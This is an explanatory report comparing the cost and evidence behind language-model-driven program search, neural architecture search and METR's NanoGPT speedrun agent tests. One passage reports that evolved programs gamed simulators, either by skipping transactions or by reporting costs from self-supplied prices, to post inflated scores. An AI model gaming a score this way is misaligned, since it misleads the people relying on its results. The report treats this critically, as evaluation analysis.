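Google also reports savings in labour. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the Gemini kernel from several months of engineering to days, though the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier figure as weeks. A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It also reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. The post does not describe how well tuned Klarna's model already was, so it is hard to tell how much of the doubling required a search.

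Novikov and colleagues plot their results against the "fraction of compute budget" without giving the budget. They write that AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates that using around 100 compute-hours on each is feasible. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours, or about 4,200 processor-days, more than the 3,150 GPU-days AmoebaNet's search took on older chips. Timing a kernel takes far less than 100 compute-hours, so the search for the Gemini kernel was probably much smaller. Even if the search took 100,000 chip-hours, the kernel would save that much over Google training runs totalling 10 million chip-hours.

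The compute figures also exclude the human work of setting up the searches. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said it set up most of the mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

### ShinkaEvolve: 150 programs for about $12

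AlphaEvolve was closed-source and its searches tested thousands of candidates, so the Tokyo company Sakana AI built an open-source alternative designed to test fewer. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes three changes to the search loop.

The first is in how the search picks parents. A program's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to

**σ(λ(F − M)) × 1 / (1 + N)**

where F is its score, M is the median score, N is the number of offspring it already has, λ sets how strongly the search favours high scores, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Of two programs with equal scores, one with no offspring is five times as likely to be chosen as one with four. The search therefore spends less time on programs it has already edited repeatedly.

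ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-duplicate programs before running them. An embedding model turns each program into a list of numbers, and if a new program's list is more than 95 percent similar to an existing one, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. Rejecting a program saves the evaluation but not the tokens used to write it. In Lange and colleagues' tests, the similarity check helped a lot and the language model's judgment helped only slightly.

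Finally, the search chooses which language model to call based on how much each model's edits have improved on earlier programs. It calls the more successful models more often but still occasionally tries the others. Large improvements count for disproportionately more, so models that sometimes make them have an advantage over models that make safe, small changes.

Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on a problem AlphaEvolve had also worked on, fitting 26 circles into a unit square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. It beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 evaluations. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, put the cost of that run at about $12, or 8 cents per program. The improvement was tiny. When they reran ShinkaEvolve, it reached a total of 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

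Some of this efficiency came from the prompt, which gave the best known total and suggested, among other things, placing larger circles in the centre and using a particular optimisation library. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve reached its record in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

### Cheaper models and smarter spending

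Most edits are small, such as changing a constant or a data structure, and a cheap model can often make them. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) sends about 90 percent of edits to small models, including one with 30 billion parameters. At fixed intervals, or when progress stalls, it gives a stronger model good programs of several kinds and prompts it to write one of a new kind. LEVI also starts by generating a set of deliberately different programs, and keeps even the weak ones so that later edits can build on more than one approach.

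Tanveer tested LEVI on seven tasks from computer systems research, which includes scheduling, networking and databases. The earlier results in the table are the best published ones from five other search systems, which used frontier models such as GPT-5. Scores are in each task's own units, and higher is better except on the first task.

| What the program decides | Best earlier score | LEVI's score | Earlier budget | LEVI's budget |
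|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to copy data between clouds (cost) | 623.69 | 578.10 | $15 | $4.50 |
| How to spread a model's parts over GPUs | 0.1453 | 0.1523 | $15 | $4.50 |
| How to order table data for a language model | 0.7750 | 0.7985 | $20 | $4.50 |
| Where to run several language models | 26.37 | 26.26 | $15 | $4.50 |
| In what order to run database transactions | 4,348 | 4,464 | $20 | $12.50 |
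| When to use cheap, interruptible machines in several regions | 66.7 | 72.4 | $25 | $4.50 |
| The same, in one region | 51.4 | 51.7 | $30 | $4.50 |

LEVI was 3.3 to 6.7 times cheaper on six tasks and 1.6 times cheaper on transaction scheduling. It had the best score on every task except placing language models, where all the systems scored about the same. The comparison mixes different models and published runs, but Tanveer also ran LEVI and three competitors with the same small model and 750 evaluations each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI averaged 67.6 on a rescaled score, compared with 59.9 for OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Removing the varied starting programs lowered LEVI's score by more than five points.

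The strong model helped less consistently. With a budget of 50 cents, adding it to the small model raised LEVI's score from 57.2 to 63.9 on spreading a model's parts over GPUs, but lowered it from 67.4 to 64.7 on transaction scheduling. Paying for a new approach is useful only when the first one can't be improved much further.

Other systems adjust the search while it runs. AdaEvolve explores more widely when improvement slows, and EvoX evolves both the programs and its rules for choosing among them. These adjustments can increase token use. Oved and colleagues measured averages of 33,900 tokens per proposal for AdaEvolve, 27,000 for EvoX and 23,000 for OpenEvolve.

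Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, built CostAda to take such differences into account. It develops several groups of programs at once and gives each step a credit of roughly

**(λG + (1 − λ)L) / (1 + λ log(1 + c))**

where G is the improvement on the best program overall, L is the improvement on the best program in the group, c is the step's cost relative to a typical call, and λ is the fraction of the budget already spent. Early on, progress within a group counts most. Later, only new overall records earn much credit, and expensive steps lose more of it.

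If two steps halfway through a search bring the same improvement but one costs six times as much, the cheaper step gets about 1.5 times the credit. The logarithm makes the penalty much milder than the difference in price, so one expensive call does not rule out a promising group.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, a search that ignores cost can end up with only about 20 percent of the achievable improvement. This can happen when every step brings the same gain but only one of ten groups is cheap and the others cost ten times as much. Real searches are rarely so lopsided. On eight benchmarks with two language models each, CostAda matched the best competitor's final result with half the budget or less in 13 of 16 cases. The budget covers only language-model calls, not the time spent running the programs.

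### TTT-Discover: training the model on one problem

In all these systems, the language model stays the same throughout the search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead keep training the model on its own attempts at a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 programs, most starting from good earlier ones, and reinforcement learning then makes the better attempts more likely.

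Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

**log(average of e^(βR))**

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2. Weighting them by reward would give the best one 40 percent of the total weight, while this formula with β = 3 gives it 87 percent. The method adjusts β during the run, because a value that is too high early on makes training unstable.

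A TTT-Discover run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt. That is a quarter of the price per program in ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run, but the total is about 40 times as high. On one GPU programming task, TTT-Discover wrote a kernel that ran in 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, less than half the best human entry's 4,531. Its gains elsewhere were often much smaller. In a past programming contest, for example, it scored 567,062, compared with 566,997 for the best human.

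Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model. On the GPU task, the trained model wrote much better programs. But the comparison matched only the number of attempts, so the baseline received no extra compute to match what went into training. The researchers also ran OpenEvolve with the same number of attempts, but caution that its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer.

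### Tests against simple methods

Researchers published successes in architecture search for several years before they tested it properly against random search, and program search has followed a similar course. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that automatically improve code or settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget.

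Gideoni and colleagues, two of whom had worked at Sakana AI, compared ShinkaEvolve with two very simple methods. One samples many independent programs from the language model and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, also adds a random selection of earlier working programs to each prompt, regardless of their scores. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge, with a budget of $20 per problem.

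On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, independent and sequential sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per mathematical problem because the three methods together already cost more than $70 per problem, and this weakens the mathematical comparison.

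How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that result. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Gideoni and colleagues also cite *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could decide whether a search succeeded.

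*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) replies that neither simple method consistently beats both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any field that Gideoni and colleagues tested, and that both simple methods do worse in three other fields. Its own method is hardly more complicated, since it samples many edits to the best program found so far and keeps no archive.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most careful comparison so far, supports a similar middle course. The researchers gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about $4, on 40 past contests from the Japanese programming site AtCoder. They published their predictions in the project's records before running the experiments, ran each method three times, and counted every call to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

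| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated short refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' own method | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | 27 | 1,402 |

In repeated short refinement, the model writes a program, revises it using test results for up to six turns, and then starts again from nothing. This method beat independent sampling by 133 points, so feedback helped. It also beat ShinkaEvolve by 158 points, because ShinkaEvolve's archive took up almost half of each prompt and left fewer tokens for testing programs. ShinkaEvolve also gained less from each program it tested, and with twice the tokens it still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. Xu and colleagues had to adapt ShinkaEvolve to start from the problem description alone, whereas Lange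 and colleagues had used it on these contests to improve programs that were already good.

Evolution may do better in longer searches, since it was still improving at the end of Oved and colleagues' comparison. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse on two mathematical tasks when it always edited the original program instead of its best later ones. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. Evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while independent prompting stalled early, but that comparison counted proposals, which favours the method with longer prompts.

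However, Gideoni and colleagues cite a later study of mathematical proof in which a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Repeated refinement looks like the best default for searches that cost a few dollars, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether the same is true at Google's scale.

### Which problems qualify

Most of these savings reduce the cost of proposing a candidate. Suppose a language model writes a program for 8 cents and a system like LEVI cuts that by 80 percent. If scoring is nearly free, the total cost also falls by about 80 percent. If scoring takes two hours of training on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, the cost per candidate falls from $4.08 to $4.016, or 1.6 percent. A cheaper model that needed even 2 percent more candidates would then cost more overall. Tanveer acknowledges that LEVI can require more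 evaluations and may be a poor choice when each one takes hours.

Slow scoring also weakens the case for independent sampling. Oved and colleagues found that one proposal by an evolutionary search uses about as many tokens as six independent samples. But if each program costs $4 to score, six samples cost almost six times as much as one proposal, so the fair comparison is between equal numbers of programs. Evolution beat sampling by an average of 9 percent when both produced the same number of programs, and by 7 percent when both had the same token budget. Most of the advantage came from one geometry problem, where evolution did 31 to 33 percent better.

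Systems research suits program search because researchers can often score a program in a simulator. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues for using AI in this field and predicts that people will concentrate on formulating problems while AI finds the algorithms. For example, AlphaEvolve scored candidates for Google's data-centre formula on a simulator fed with past workloads, and engineers checked the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. The formula only ranks machines that can already run the job, so even a bad formula could not assign a job to a machine without room for it. Because the formula runs continuously across all of Google's data centres, a gain of less than 1 percent is worth a great deal.

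Even a fast simulator can give misleading scores if programs exploit its mistakes. When Oved and colleagues excluded transaction schedulers that skipped most of their transactions, AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold lead over independent sampling fell to 2 percent. The simulator for copying data between clouds calculated costs from prices that the program itself supplied, so a program could deliver all the data and still report a fraction of the true cost. Both tasks are among the seven Tanveer used to test LEVI, and small gains on them are hard to trust without a similar check.

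Noisy scores cause a different problem, which is that luck can largely decide which program wins. Gideoni and colleagues searched for programs that call a small language model several times to solve competition mathematics questions. Scoring one program typically costs $1 to $10, and most researchers use only about 100 questions, too few for reliable scores. On new questions, the winners from every search method did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Cutting the noise to half a percentage point would have made each evaluation more than 20 times as expensive. Testing every program briefly and retesting only the top fifth costs about half as much as testing them all thoroughly. With this method, independent sampling found a program that held up on new questions.

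In searches for better ways to train neural networks, scoring a candidate is usually both slow and noisy. Lange and colleagues could test 150 candidates for circle packing, but only 30 when each one required training a language model.

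## Language models that design neural architectures

A language model can write the code for a new neural network in minutes, but researchers still have to train the network to find out whether it works. Training one candidate took about an hour on an old gaming GPU in one low-budget search, and 21 hours on a data-centre GPU in another. Researchers have limited the total compute by training far fewer candidates than the 12,800 trained in a 2016 search, in one case only 63. Even so, GPU time usually makes up most of the cost.

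### ASI-Arch: 1,773 experiments

The boldest claims for this kind of search came from Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their system, ASI-Arch, looks for new forms of linear attention. A standard Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead, so the work only doubles. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design of this kind, and repeated five steps:

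1. Pick a parent at random from the ten best designs so far, plus four others from the top 50 as examples.
2. Have a language model explain a change to the parent and write the code for it.
3. Reject the change if it repeats an earlier idea, runs too slowly on long texts or lets the network see the words it is supposed to predict.
4. Train a version with 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. If training crashes, the language model reads the error log and repairs the code.
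5. Score the result, compare it with findings from research papers, and store the analysis for later proposals.

The score is

**fitness = (σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J) / 3**

where the two Δs are improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in test accuracy, σ is an S-shaped function that limits the effect of extreme values, and J is a language model's rating of the design from 0 to 1. A third of the score is therefore an opinion, and a design that the judge likes can outrank one that trains better. The search also threw out any candidate whose loss was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably meant the network was seeing the answers.

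ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and used about 20,000 GPU-hours. Roughly half of that time went to the search with 20-million-parameter models, which averaged 5.6 GPU-hours per candidate. The rest went to testing promising designs at larger sizes. The team counted 106 designs as state of the art. By the team's own classification, about 52 percent of the ideas came from the research literature, 38 percent from the system's earlier experiments and 10 percent from neither. The best designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, which are both standard components.

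### The claimed scaling law for discovery

Liu, Nan and colleagues plotted the number of state-of-the-art designs found so far against the compute used, got a nearly straight line, and called it the first scaling law for scientific discovery. The line is weak evidence for such a law, because a search that learns nothing and draws designs at random would also produce a straight line. ASI-Arch found 106 winners in 1,773 experiments, a rate of 6 percent. If each random design had a 6 percent chance of beating a fixed baseline, the search would find about 60 winners in 1,000 draws and 120 in 2,000.

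The count also doesn't measure how good the designs are. A hundred variants that each slightly beat DeltaNet would count as a hundred discoveries, whereas scaling laws for training language models relate compute to the model's error. A more convincing test would plot the quality of the best design against compute, over several runs, next to the same curve for independent samples from the same language model.

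There is little published criticism. A post on the forum LessWrong, *asi arch does this hold up*, accepts that the engineering is real but compares the system to an "industrial assembly line" and denies that it reveals a universal law of discovery. The forum flagged the post as too low in quality under its rules on AI-written text, so it carries little weight. The researchers have since softened their claim somewhat, and the main text of a later version describes a near-linear trend instead of a law.

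That version also has better evidence that the system's design helps. Liu, Nan and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve the same inexpensive language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37 percent of attempts, compared with 8 percent for OpenEvolve. Its best design cut DeltaNet's training loss by 6.4 percent, while OpenEvolve's best cut it by 0.9 percent.

### Seventeen tasks for $988

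*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) used language models much more sparingly. Its system, AgentNAS, first has Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose up to eight networks at a time, with their training settings. Each network trains for 30 percent of its planned length, up to one GPU-hour, and the model uses the results to propose more. This phase ends after at most 160 evaluations.

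The language model then splits the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable parts for each. Regularized evolution, the method behind AmoebaNet, then tries combinations of these parts. This second phase has its own limit of 160 evaluations, so one run can use up to 320. After each phase, the system trains the eight leading candidates in full and keeps the best.

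Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including classifying heart rhythms and satellite images, finding cosmic-ray marks in telescope pictures and predicting distances within proteins. On seven of the tasks, they did not tell the language model what the data represented. AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of the 17 tasks, and some of those published results came from networks that experts had designed for the task. The language model's own best network already beat the published results on ten.

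The evolutionary phase was less reliable. When the researchers repeated six tasks ten times each, it produced a statistically significant improvement on three. Random search over the same slots did as well as evolution, with each scoring higher on three tasks. As in the NASNet experiments, the search space mattered more than the search method, but here a language model built the search space, at an average cost of $2 per task.

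The 17 runs cost $988 in total, $220 for the language model and $768 for GPUs. The cost per task ranged from $12 for recognising hand gestures from muscle signals to $102 for heart rhythms. The language-model cost depended mainly on the length of the code. It was highest, at $34, for a chess task, for which the model wrote elaborate networks with a branch for each type of piece.

GPU time was cheap because the researchers used the RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 gaming card, and priced it at about 8 cents an hour. They charged for all the time each eight-GPU machine was in use, about 9,500 GPU-hours, but their separate figures for GPU time add up to only about 4,600. Roughly half of the GPU cost therefore seems to have been for idle cards, presumably while the language model was writing code or the last slow candidate was finishing.

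### Twenty thousand proposals, 151 trained networks

Another way to save GPU time is to generate many designs and train only the most promising. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to spiking networks, whose units send each other brief on-or-off signals, as neurons do. On suitable hardware, spiking networks could use far less energy than ordinary ones, but designs borrowed from ordinary networks may not work well for them. When the researchers built 97 ASI-Arch designs as both ordinary and spiking networks, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.30, meaning they agreed on only about 65 percent of pairs.

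OpenArchEvo starts from 20 human designs converted to spiking networks. In each of ten rounds, it calls Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 2,000 times to rewrite or combine earlier designs. About half of the proposals fail because the code doesn't work or the network is nearly identical to an existing one. For the 1,080 that remain, the system measures 21 properties that can be measured without training, such as the number of parameters and how often the units fire. A statistical model uses these properties to predict performance, and the system trains up to 16 candidates with high predicted performance and unusual designs.

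Over the whole search, OpenArchEvo trained 151 of about 10,800 accepted designs. Each trained design took about one hour on a small text collection and 20 hours on a task with long nested lists of operations, for a total of 3,171 hours on V100 GPUs. Training all 10,800 would have taken one GPU about 26 years. Calls to the language model cost about $170 in total, or less than a cent each.

The filter contributed less than these numbers suggest. In smaller searches that Zhao and colleagues repeated three times, the best network had a perplexity of 57.5 when the system sampled designs without evolution or prediction. Prediction alone lowered this to 57.3, and adding evolution lowered it to 56.2.

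The main search, which ran only once, produced the network NeuroGate. On WikiText-103, a larger text collection that the search had not used, NeuroGate reached a perplexity of 26.4, compared with 33.2 for the best earlier spiking network and 27.5 for an ordinary DeltaNet. Zhao and colleagues estimate that its arithmetic would use about a thirtieth of the energy used by the arithmetic in a standard Transformer of the same size. They did not measure this on a chip, and the estimate leaves out memory access, which can use a lot of energy.

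### Population Evolution: small datasets before large ones

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, applied language-model search to a much more expensive problem, training a language model from scratch. Their method, Population Evolution, comes from Meta and runs five searches side by side on small samples of the training text. GPT-5.5 can change the architecture, the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule. A change that works in one search goes through a series of tests, each with a minimum gain in accuracy over the unmodified model:

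| Stage | Share of the training text | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Search on one sample | 2% or 5% | 2% |
| Retraining on the other four samples | 2% or 5% | 1% on at least two |
| Two intermediate runs | about 10% each | 2% on both |
| Full training | 100% | 1% to count as a success |

The five searches share their results, including failures, so later proposals can build on ideas from the other searches. The language model never receives the results of full training. Peng and colleagues wanted to prevent a few early successes from leading all five searches to similar designs.

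They compared this with five searches that trained every candidate on the full text, using the same total GPU time. The direct searches had time to train 70 candidates, and none reached the 1 percent threshold. Population Evolution made 500 proposals and trained 39 of them in full, of which 13 succeeded. Its best gain, 2.48 percent, came from averaging the model's weights over roughly the last fifth of training. The best gain from direct search was 0.92 percent.

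According to the published figures, the 500 small runs together took about as many training steps as 19 full runs. The search also included 39 full runs, and the tests in between took the equivalent of about 12 more. More than half of the budget still went to full training, but on candidates with a one-in-three chance of success.

The size of the gains is less certain than the advantage over direct search. The researchers tuned the unmodified model's settings on each small sample but not for full training, which would have taken too much compute. For full training, they used a learning rate less than half the lowest that tuning had chosen for any sample. Candidates could change the learning-rate schedule, so some may have gained by correcting a poor setting. The same concern applies to a second set of searches, for a model that processes images and text, where 57 of 61 fully trained candidates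 succeeded.

Meta's policy did not allow exact figures for GPU time, so the paper gives only orders of magnitude. A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours for either of these models, hundreds for ranking recommendations, and tens for predicting how long people will watch a video. As a rough check, training the language model's 185 million parameters on 97 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, or 76 hours on an H200 GPU running at 40 percent of its peak speed. Seventy such runs would take about 5,300 GPU-hours.

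### Proposals and evaluations

These figures allow a rough division of each search's compute. The GPU-hours for ASI-Arch cover only its 20-million-parameter stage, and the GPU-hours for Population Evolution are the estimate above divided across 500 proposals.

| Search | Candidates trained | Language-model cost per candidate | GPU-hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 12,800 | none | 21 to 42 (K40) |
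| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | – | 5.6 |
| ASI-Arch, adapted to spiking networks | 39 | $11 | 21 (V100) |
| OpenArchEvo | 151 | $1.13 | 21 (V100) |
| AgentNAS, all 17 tasks | about 4,500 | $0.05 | 1 (RTX 2080 Ti) |
| Population Evolution, language model | 500 | – | 11 (H200) |

In AgentNAS, language-model proposals made up 22 percent of the total cost, and the share would have been lower on more expensive GPUs. If a V100 rents for 50 cents an hour, OpenArchEvo's evaluations cost about $1,600, and its proposals account for less than a tenth of the total. Population Evolution used 5,300 GPU-hours, which cost $10,600 at $2 an hour. Its 500 proposals would add less than 5 percent to that, even at a dollar each.

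Proposals from an elaborate system can be expensive, though. Zhao and colleagues adapted ASI-Arch to spiking networks and spent about $440 on language models to get 39 trained designs. Their system used nine agents and about 25,000 prompt tokens per working program, compared with one agent and 1,200 tokens in OpenArchEvo. At 50 cents per GPU-hour, proposing a design cost as much as training it. The best result was also worse than OpenArchEvo's, although the comparison used only one run of each system and OpenArchEvo trained almost four times as many networks.

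ASI-Arch trained about 1/7 as many candidates as Zoph and Le's 2016 search, Population Evolution 1/26 and OpenArchEvo 1/85. Language models account for only part of this reduction, because these three searches started from strong human designs and looked for improvements, whereas Zoph and Le's controller started with no information about good networks. GPU-hours per candidate have fallen much less than the number of candidates, and today's GPUs are many times faster than a K40, so each candidate probably takes more computation than in 2016.

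### Whether the winners hold up in larger models

The best evidence on larger models comes from another search for linear attention. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra backgrounds in different sciences and let them build on each other's results. They trained only 63 candidates, each with about 150 million parameters. The winner, CFDN, adds a second, simpler memory to a human design called GDN2. The researchers then trained both designs at 1.3 billion parameters with equal compute.

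| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions (% correct) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding facts planted in a text (% correct) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

CFDN beat GDN2 on every measure at the larger size, but most of its advantages had shrunk. The improvement on WikiText fell from 3.1 to 1.9 percent, and the improvement on finding planted facts fell from four points to less than half a point. On the quick version of the planted-facts test, which guided the search, the score had jumped from 29 to 50 percent. CFDN's common-sense accuracy went from slightly worse than GDN2's to almost two points better.

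To confirm the search result, Liu, An and colleagues trained four architectures at 1.3 billion parameters. Each run took about 58 times as much compute as one candidate in the search, and the four together took nearly four times as much as all 63 candidates.

The team also scaled ASI-Arch's winning designs up to 1.3 billion parameters, 65 times the size used in the search. In the team's own measurements, the five finalists processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second in training than DeltaNet, the design they are meant to replace, and needed 42 to 99 percent more memory. A lab with a fixed budget would have to train them on less text, which could cancel a small gain in quality. The team also had its system turn the lessons from its best designs into rules and apply them to 340-million-parameter models from three other families. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in the family most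 like DeltaNet, and by 0.35 and 0.14 points in the other two.

Population Evolution increases the amount of text from stage to stage but keeps the language model at 185 million parameters. The image-and-text model had 646 million trainable parameters. The largest model in any of these studies had 3 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues used it to test new reinforcement-learning rules for writing code. The best rule raised the number of problems solved by 6.6 percent on the set used to select it. On 632 other problems, the model solved 23.10 percent with that rule and 23.26 percent with the original.

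AgentNAS includes no tests at larger scale, and its biggest network had 67 million parameters. In full-scale tests of spiking networks, all three designs that Zhao and colleagues selected beat earlier spiking networks on WikiText-103. But on six long-sequence tasks, two of the three had lower average accuracy than the converted DeltaNet that the search had started with.

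## AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun: what each dollar buys

In the searches described so far, people wrote the loop that chose candidates and decided how thoroughly to test each one. Researchers now also give this work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, sometimes for days. We can compare the cost of agents and people using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers have spent two years improving the same small training program. In a test published in July 2026, the best agent made that program about 1.5 percent faster for $10,000. The same improvement would have cost roughly $3,750 in human labour. Newer models look considerably better, but they too have mostly recombined known methods.

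### The speedrun

Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Timing stops when the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28, meaning it gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27 on average. According to the competition's home page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. That reproduction took 45 minutes.

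Contributors may change almost anything, including the architecture and optimizer, but not the stream of training text. Because losses vary from run to run, a new record needs enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. A run at that speed takes 0.19 GPU-hours, which costs 38 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. Testing a new idea costs somewhat more because the recorded time excludes compilation, which in early 2025 took about five minutes the first time a program ran.

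In April 2026, the research organisation METR published a history of the competition that traced where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing work multiplied the speed by a further 3.0, and original inventions by a further 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records came from an original invention, the optimizer Muon, compared with about a third of the records since.

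### Muon, from a small race to trillion-parameter models

Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Like AdamW, it starts from momentum, a running average of past gradients. For a weight matrix, the momentum is also a matrix, which factors as USVᵀ. U and V contain a set of directions, and S contains the strength of the update along each one. Muon replaces USVᵀ with UVᵀ, so every direction gets about the same strength and a few strong ones cannot dominate.

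Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the momentum matrix down to get X, then repeats this step five times:

**X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X**

Two directions with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 end up with strengths of 0.77 and 0.71. Jordan found that getting every strength closer to 1 made little difference and would have taken more steps. Muon needs less memory than Adam and adds less than 2 percent to the running time.

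Many of these choices came from an earlier competition to train CIFAR-10 classifiers quickly, and they have since been used at much larger scale. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Trinity among the large models trained with Muon. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. But Jordan expects some of the speedrun's other tricks not to scale, so Muon's success doesn't guarantee that other small-scale gains will carry over to frontier models.

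### The price of a 1 percent speedup

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon. If A(x) is the improvement an agent achieves with x dollars and P(x) is the improvement people achieve with the same sum, the horizon is the budget H at which

**A(H) = P(H)**

H is the budget above which people become a better buy than the agent. The measure only works if an agent's returns diminish faster than a person's, because there is no horizon if agents stay ahead at every budget.

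METR therefore had to estimate what human progress costs. It asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours in total and produced a combined speedup of 9.8 percent, or roughly 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the labour behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The model underestimated the hours for the six records the contributors had described, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58 and arrived at about 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour, each 1 percent speedup costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

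This price hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, even though good ideas should have become harder to find. It may well be too low, because it leaves out the work behind published papers that inspired some of the records. It also leaves out the roughly 500 hours that one contributor estimated he had spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which he didn't assign to any record. Dividing those hours among his 18 records would add about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 that the two contributors reported for the six records.

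### Six models with $10,000 each

METR gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on record 78, which was 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s for its experiments, and the budget covered both GPU time and language-model fees. Experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of most bills.

The agents' own measurements overstated their progress, because some variants looked faster only by luck. When METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave both models a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8's final program was about 1.5 percent faster than the starting one, and GPT-5.5's was about 1 percent faster.

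Because the human price is so uncertain, METR also calculated horizons for a much lower and a much higher one. With a fixed price per 1 percent, the horizon equals that price multiplied by the agent's speedup at the crossing point. Dividing the horizon by the price therefore gives the agent's progress at that level of spending:

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup at that point |
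|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

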